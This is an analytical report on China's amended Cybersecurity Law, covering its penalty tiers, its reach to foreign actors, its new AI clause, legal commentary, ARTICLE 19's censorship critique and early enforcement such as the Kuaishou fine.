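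The committee also recommended deleting the word "may" from the penalties for the gravest failures to deal with prohibited content. The bill had provided that, on top of a fine, the authorities "may" suspend a platform's business, close its website or app, or revoke its licences. In CISTEC's translation of the adopted Article 69, the authorities impose the fine and order one of these measures, whereas for less grave cases they "can" do so. Geopolitechs' translation has "may" in both places, which does not fit the committee's report. If the deletion took effect as the committee described it, a regulator that puts a content failure in the top tier can no longer fine the platform without also ordering one of these measures, though it can choose a milder one, such as a temporary suspension.

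Penalties for neglecting network security, by contrast, became lighter at some point after March. In both translations, the adopted Article 61 provides only for fines when such neglect has serious consequences, whereas the March draft also included the power to suspend a business or revoke its licences. The committee did not list this among its main changes, so the drafters may have removed the power before the first reading.

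The committee also made two additions on personal information. A new paragraph in Article 42 requires network operators that handle such information to comply with the Cybersecurity Law, the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and other relevant legislation. All of these already applied, so the paragraph mainly serves as a cross-reference. The other addition, in Article 71, makes the police responsible for punishing people who steal, buy or sell personal information on a scale too small to be a crime. The police are to apply other laws and regulations.

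### Foreign actors under Article 77

The amendment also extended the law's reach over people and organisations abroad. The old Article 75 applied to foreigners only when they attacked, broke into, disrupted or damaged China's critical information infrastructure and caused serious consequences. The authorities could then pursue them under the law, and the Ministry of Public Security and other departments could freeze their assets or impose other sanctions.

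Article 77, which replaces it, covers any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. It also makes foreigners legally liable even if the consequences are not serious. As Zhang (2026) points out in *China*, a note for the US Law Library of Congress, only sanctions still require serious consequences. The old article did not apply to someone abroad who broke into an ordinary Chinese retailer's network and copied a small customer file. Under the new one, that person is liable, but the ministry could freeze their assets only if the harm were serious.

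The new Article 77 drops the old list of attacks and intrusions and does not define what endangers cybersecurity. Another article in the law uses the phrase for breaking into networks, disrupting their normal operation and stealing data. A third, on the duties of internet users, lists endangering cybersecurity separately from spreading prohibited content. This suggests that the drafters of Article 77 had hacking in mind more than speech, but the wording does not rule out a broader reading.

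The drafters had probably widened the article by the first reading in September, because the committee did not mention the change on October 24, even though it recorded one as small as the deletion of "may". The legislature acknowledged the wider scope in an October 29 notice on the NPC's website, quoted by CISTEC, that lists wider application abroad among the amendment's purposes.

### The vote and the adopted decision

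The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on October 28, the last day of a five-day session, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The committee passed four other bills the same day, including the Maritime Law and an amendment to the Environmental Protection Tax Law. President Xi promulgated the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law by Order No. 61. The bill took 50 days from first reading to adoption, compared with more than 16 months for the original law.

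The decision has 14 items. Geopolitechs' English translation and CISTEC's Japanese one agree on the article numbers and the amounts of the fines.

| Item | Article in the amended law | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (new) | Party leadership and cyber power |
| 2 | 19 (old 18) | Deletes the paragraph on new security methods |
| 3 | 20 (new) | Artificial intelligence |
| 4 | 42 (old 40) | Reference to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law |
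| 5 | 61 (old 59) | Graded fines for neglecting network security |
| 6 | 62 (old 60) | Top fines for malicious programs and unrepaired product flaws with grave results |
| 7 | 63 (new) | Sale of uncertified equipment |
| 8 | 64 (old 61) | Closure of apps, as well as websites, for failing to check users' identities |
| 9 | 65 (old 62) | Higher fines for unlawful security testing or publication of vulnerabilities |
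| 10 | 67 (old 65) | Infrastructure operators must remove security risks from unreviewed products |
| 11 | 69 (old 68 and part of 69) | Platforms' failures to deal with prohibited content |
| 12 | 71 (old 64, 66 and 70) | Refers content, personal information and data export violations to other laws |
| 13 | 73 (new) | Leniency under the Administrative Penalty Law |
| 14 | 77 (old 75) | Foreign actors |

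Item 9 raises the ordinary maximum fine for an organisation tenfold, to 1 million yuan, though it has drawn less notice than the fines for data leaks. It covers anyone who breaks state rules when testing network security or publishing information about vulnerabilities, viruses and attacks, so it matters to security researchers as well as companies.

NPC Observer lists the vote on the amendment as "N/A", although it records the near-unanimous 2016 vote on the original law. Readers cannot infer from the missing figure how much opposition there was. The amended law took effect on January 1, 2026.

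## How officials, lawyers, AI analysts and rights groups judged the amendment

Law firms disagree about what Article 20 requires of AI developers. Haynes Boone, in *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026), says the article requires operators, including foreign ones, to build risk controls into the whole life cycle of AI development. Greenberg Traurig, in *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, says the amendment does not change operators' duties and, on AI, only sets policy and regulatory goals.

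The adopted text supports Greenberg Traurig's reading. In Geopolitechs' translation, the state is the subject of every sentence in Article 20, and the article mentions neither operators nor a life cycle. Haynes Boone quotes the article accurately later in the same alert, so the firm probably inferred the duty from the words on monitoring risks and supervising safety. A company without such controls does not break Article 20, but the firm's reading may be a sensible forecast, since regulators who monitor AI risks will want something from developers.

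Other firms fall between the two. CMS writes of "framework-level requirements" and acknowledges that detailed rules do not exist yet, but still advises AI companies to align their data security, model risk assessment and content controls with the new principles. Of these, Article 20 mentions only risk assessment. Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, reads the article as a signal of intent without any means of carrying it out, and expects implementing rules or technical standards to follow. DLA Piper calls it a "general clause" that may prepare the way for more regulation. Changhao's description of it as China's first statutory provision on AI governance is consistent with these readings, because a provision can be the first of its kind and still bind only the state.

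AI companies have binding duties under other rules. Haynes Boone points to the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services and to separate rules on labelling AI-generated content. Users of AI tools can also get into trouble. Fangda Partners gives an example that does not involve Article 20, in which a marketing team publishes an AI-generated map of China with the border in the wrong place. The authorities may see the map as disrespectful to China's sovereignty, so Fangda recommends that a person check all such material before it is published.

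Chinese officials and academics have talked less about duties than about balancing AI development with safety. An official of the CAC's legal bureau told the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that the amendment contains both measures to support AI and safety provisions, Jin reported. In the same article, Zhao Peng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the law should encourage innovation while helping the technology fit smoothly into society, and so protect the legal rights it affects. *构建多方协同治理格局*, by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, also finds that the amendment addresses both development and safety. Zhang's summary includes "innovating" safety supervision, which seems to echo the October 24 wording that the Standing Committee changed before the vote.

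"Balance" fairly describes the first paragraph of Article 20, which covers research, computing power and wider use as well as ethics, monitoring and supervision. Zhao's point about rights has less support in the text, because the article does not mention the people AI systems affect or give them any claim. The Personal Information Protection Law may give them one where their data is involved.

### Article 20 and a general AI law

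The day after the vote, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) said that work on a single comprehensive AI law had stalled, and described the AI article as part of a strategic shift to a more flexible, sector-by-sector approach. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had each listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee. The State Council dropped the draft from its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI.

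Zhang Yanlai, who heads a law firm in Zhejiang province, told Caixin that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical while a comprehensive AI law was not ready. Zhang also thought the new clause would give later AI safety rules a legal basis. This may be Article 20's most concrete effect. A ministry that writes rules on AI risk can now cite a national law that mentions the subject, instead of relying on more general provisions.

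Caixin's reading is now partly out of date. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, told the full NPC that the legislature would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, called such legislation a global problem and said it had to balance regulation with safeguards, according to *Global Times*' *外媒关注中国高质量立法* (2026).

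The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, revised on April 20, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. The plan includes "healthy development of artificial intelligence" among its preparatory projects, along with online violence and farm support. The responsible bodies are to do the research and drafting for these projects, and the Standing Committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

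The government has used stronger language. In May the State Council's plan called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation and promised better rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, also spoke of speeding up research on a comprehensive law. On November 3 the state planning agency held a briefing on the new five-year plan, and the next day Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. China still had no national AI law at that point.

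Caixin was right that the draft had stalled, but "shift away" now looks too strong because the government has returned to the idea of a general AI law. The legislature has not yet set a date for it. Article 20 looks more like a temporary measure than a replacement for that law.

### How severe the amendment is

The law firm Haynes Boone calls this the "strictest amendment" to the law, but the law has been amended only once. The adopted text is milder for large companies than the CAC's first proposal because it contains no fine based on turnover. It is much stricter than the 2016 law, although some fines did not change, such as the one for critical infrastructure operators that refuse to correct a failing. Haynes Boone therefore overstates the change when it writes that fines rise significantly at every level.

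The March 2025 draft included an emergency power to shut down websites and apps after a massive data leak, but the adopted article on such leaks does not. Haynes Boone also describes this as a new power, and may have had the draft in mind. CMS makes the better point that, where the authorities can close an app, losing it temporarily can hurt an internet company more than any of the new fines.

The amendment did not extend security reviews to new buyers or suppliers, though Haynes Boone's reference to "expanded" supply-chain obligations might suggest it did. Jin describes a telecoms company that won a contract from a provincial tax authority and then lost it because the network equipment in its bid had not passed mandatory certification when the bids were opened. The amendment closed a gap by allowing suppliers that sell such equipment to be fined as well, under Article 63.

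Haynes Boone and CMS give different figures for the increase in the maximum personal fine because they compare it with different old limits. The new maximum is twenty times the old one for managers at ordinary operators, which Haynes Boone uses, and ten times the old one at critical infrastructure operators, which CMS uses.

More companies are likely to notice the power to fine a business immediately for a first breach. Greenberg Traurig points out that it covers content as well as network security. Under the old law, a platform that left prohibited posts online faced a fine only if it refused to comply or the case was serious.

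On the day the amended law took effect, *Legal Daily* published the fullest Chinese account of what companies face, by Fang Yu, counsel at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段*, Fang (2026) advises infrastructure operators to set up a proper security body, name the person in charge, and check their purchasing, daily operation and internal controls. Fang also advises them to plan, build and run security measures together with the systems those measures protect. Fang tells livestreaming, short-video and social media companies, and the agencies that manage online performers, to review their content risks and train staff regularly.

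Fang treats data leaks as a new kind of liability, because the 2016 law did not name them as a ground for heavier fines. The amendment reinforces incident reporting rules that the CAC issued in September 2025. According to Inside Privacy, these rules give an operator four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of personal information about a million people or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. A full report is due within 72 hours. Late or false reports can lead to penalties, and prompt reporting may reduce any penalty. Four hours is very little time to establish what has leaked, so many companies will have to report before they know how large a fine they face.

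### Security or censorship

The sharpest criticism came from ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression. In mid-2025 it warned that the CAC's draft "doubles down" on repressive digital norms by making censorship and surveillance central to cybersecurity. It objected to fines of up to 10 million yuan for platforms that failed to block prohibited content, and to vague terms such as "particularly serious" consequences. It also suspected that the higher fines for managers were a way of outsourcing oversight to companies. The draft had no article on AI at that stage, so the group's criticism did not address Article 20.

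The content provisions it objected to remained in the adopted law, and its complaint about vagueness applies more strongly to them than to the network security provisions. Article 61 gives an example of particularly serious consequences, the loss of an infrastructure system's main functions, but Article 69, on prohibited content, gives none. Regulators therefore have to decide for themselves when a failure to delete posts warrants the top penalties.

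ARTICLE 19 was only partly right to warn that higher fines for supplying software or technical help for prohibited activities could affect security researchers and people who provide VPNs, which let users get around China's internet controls. The adopted decision does not change the law's penalty for supplying hacking tools or support, so VPN providers are in much the same position under this law as before. The heavier fines apply instead to people who break the rules on testing networks or publishing vulnerabilities, which gives researchers reason to worry.

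The group also linked the draft to China's ambition to spread its model of internet governance abroad. Article 3, which lawmakers added later, commits the country to becoming a cyber power, but nothing in the amendment deals with promoting Chinese rules elsewhere, so the objection applies to Chinese diplomacy rather than to the amendment.

Wang Ruihe's explanation of the bill openly listed illegal online information among the cybersecurity risks. Fang calls the law the main statutory basis for China's content rules and describes a complete process in which users must not post prohibited material, platforms monitor content in real time and regulators check the platforms. Fang writes that the amendment increases platforms' legal responsibility for monitoring content and cooperating with the authorities.

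ARTICLE 19 and Fang describe the same system but disagree about whether it belongs in a cybersecurity law. ARTICLE 19 accepts that networks need rules against attacks but argues that protecting infrastructure must not be conflated with controlling information. Zhao Peng argues that the extra tier of fines for content makes punishment more precise because it separates the gravest failures from ordinary ones. This defends the scale of fines but does not answer ARTICLE 19's objection to the duty itself. Even with more finely graded fines, a platform may remove lawful criticism to avoid a fine, and a higher maximum gives it more reason to do so.

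### Foreign companies

CMS warns that no official has clarified which "activities that endanger the cybersecurity" of China make a foreign company or person liable under Article 77. In the firm's view, any foreign business with operations, users or data linked to China faces heavier obligations. However, Article 77 itself creates no compliance programme.

How far the amendment might reach abroad depends on the meaning of "cybersecurity". Inside Privacy discusses the change under the heading of cross-border cyber attacks. Greenberg Traurig thinks the term could also cover the security of personal and other sensitive data collected in China, even after a company has moved the data abroad. On that reading, a foreign company that keeps such data on a poorly protected server in Singapore could be liable for endangering China's cybersecurity, even if it has attacked no one. Greenberg Traurig also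 notes that Article 2 still confines the law's general scope to networks within China, which gives such a company an argument against the broader reading.

When Greenberg Traurig published its analysis in early 2026, the authorities had not announced any investigation or penalty against a company outside China. The firm nevertheless advised businesses that service Chinese customers' IT systems from abroad to reassess their exposure.

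### Enforcement in 2026

Before the amendment, regulators issued about three warnings for every operator they fined. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that in 2025 local branches of the CAC summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. If regulators use their new power to impose immediate fines, the ratio of warnings to fines should fall in 2026.

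The first cases after January 1 offer little evidence about the new tiers. On January 16 the Shanghai internet regulator published a group of model cases, including one against a logistics technology company (Digital Policy Alert, *Shanghai Cyberspace Administration published typical data protection enforcement cases including cybersecurity enforcement*, 2026). Given the date, these cases probably concerned conduct from 2025.

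A much larger case followed on February 6, when the Beijing internet regulator fined the short-video company Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan ($17.1 million). Obscene videos had disrupted many livestreams on its app on the night of December 22, 2025, and the company temporarily closed its livestreaming portal, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026) reports that the regulator found Kuaishou had neglected its cybersecurity obligations, failed to fix system vulnerabilities promptly and failed to stop or remove illegal content immediately. Kuaishou apologised and admitted weaknesses in its security, emergency alerts and management. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* (2026) says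 that the Beijing office acted under the guidance of the national CAC.

It is unclear how the regulator arrived at Kuaishou's fine of 119.1 million yuan. The failure happened ten days before the amendment took effect, when the maximum fine for leaving prohibited content online was 500,000 yuan, and even the new maximum is only 10 million. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law, according to MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026). It may have treated the many livestreams as separate violations or counted unlawful gains in the total, but both explanations are guesses.

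If regulators can reach such sums by either route, the fixed ceilings of 2025 protect large companies less than they appear to, and the loss of the turnover fine matters less too. The case also supports ARTICLE 19's complaint about vague terms, because a platform cannot tell from the penalty articles how much it would have to pay for a similar incident.

The CAC has tried to make penalties more predictable. Its provisions on discretionary benchmarks, in force since August 2025, set out when its offices should reduce a penalty. DLA Piper, summarising these provisions together with the Administrative Penalty Law, lists grounds that include repairing the harm, acting under coercion, cooperating with investigators and disclosing a violation that the authorities did not know about. The CAC official quoted by Jin said that the amended law's leniency clause, Article 73, would give enforcement "warmth"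 as well as force. Haynes Boone calls the clause a "safe harbor" but warns that it gives no blanket immunity, and suggests that companies keep records of their precautions to support a plea for leniency.

Police forces also enforce the law and have their own penalty benchmarks. The Beijing police standard sets three levels of penalty for ordinary operators that neglect security: a warning, a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, and a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. It uses the article numbers and fine amounts from the 2016 law, so it has no level for an immediate fine or for the higher fines after a large data leak.
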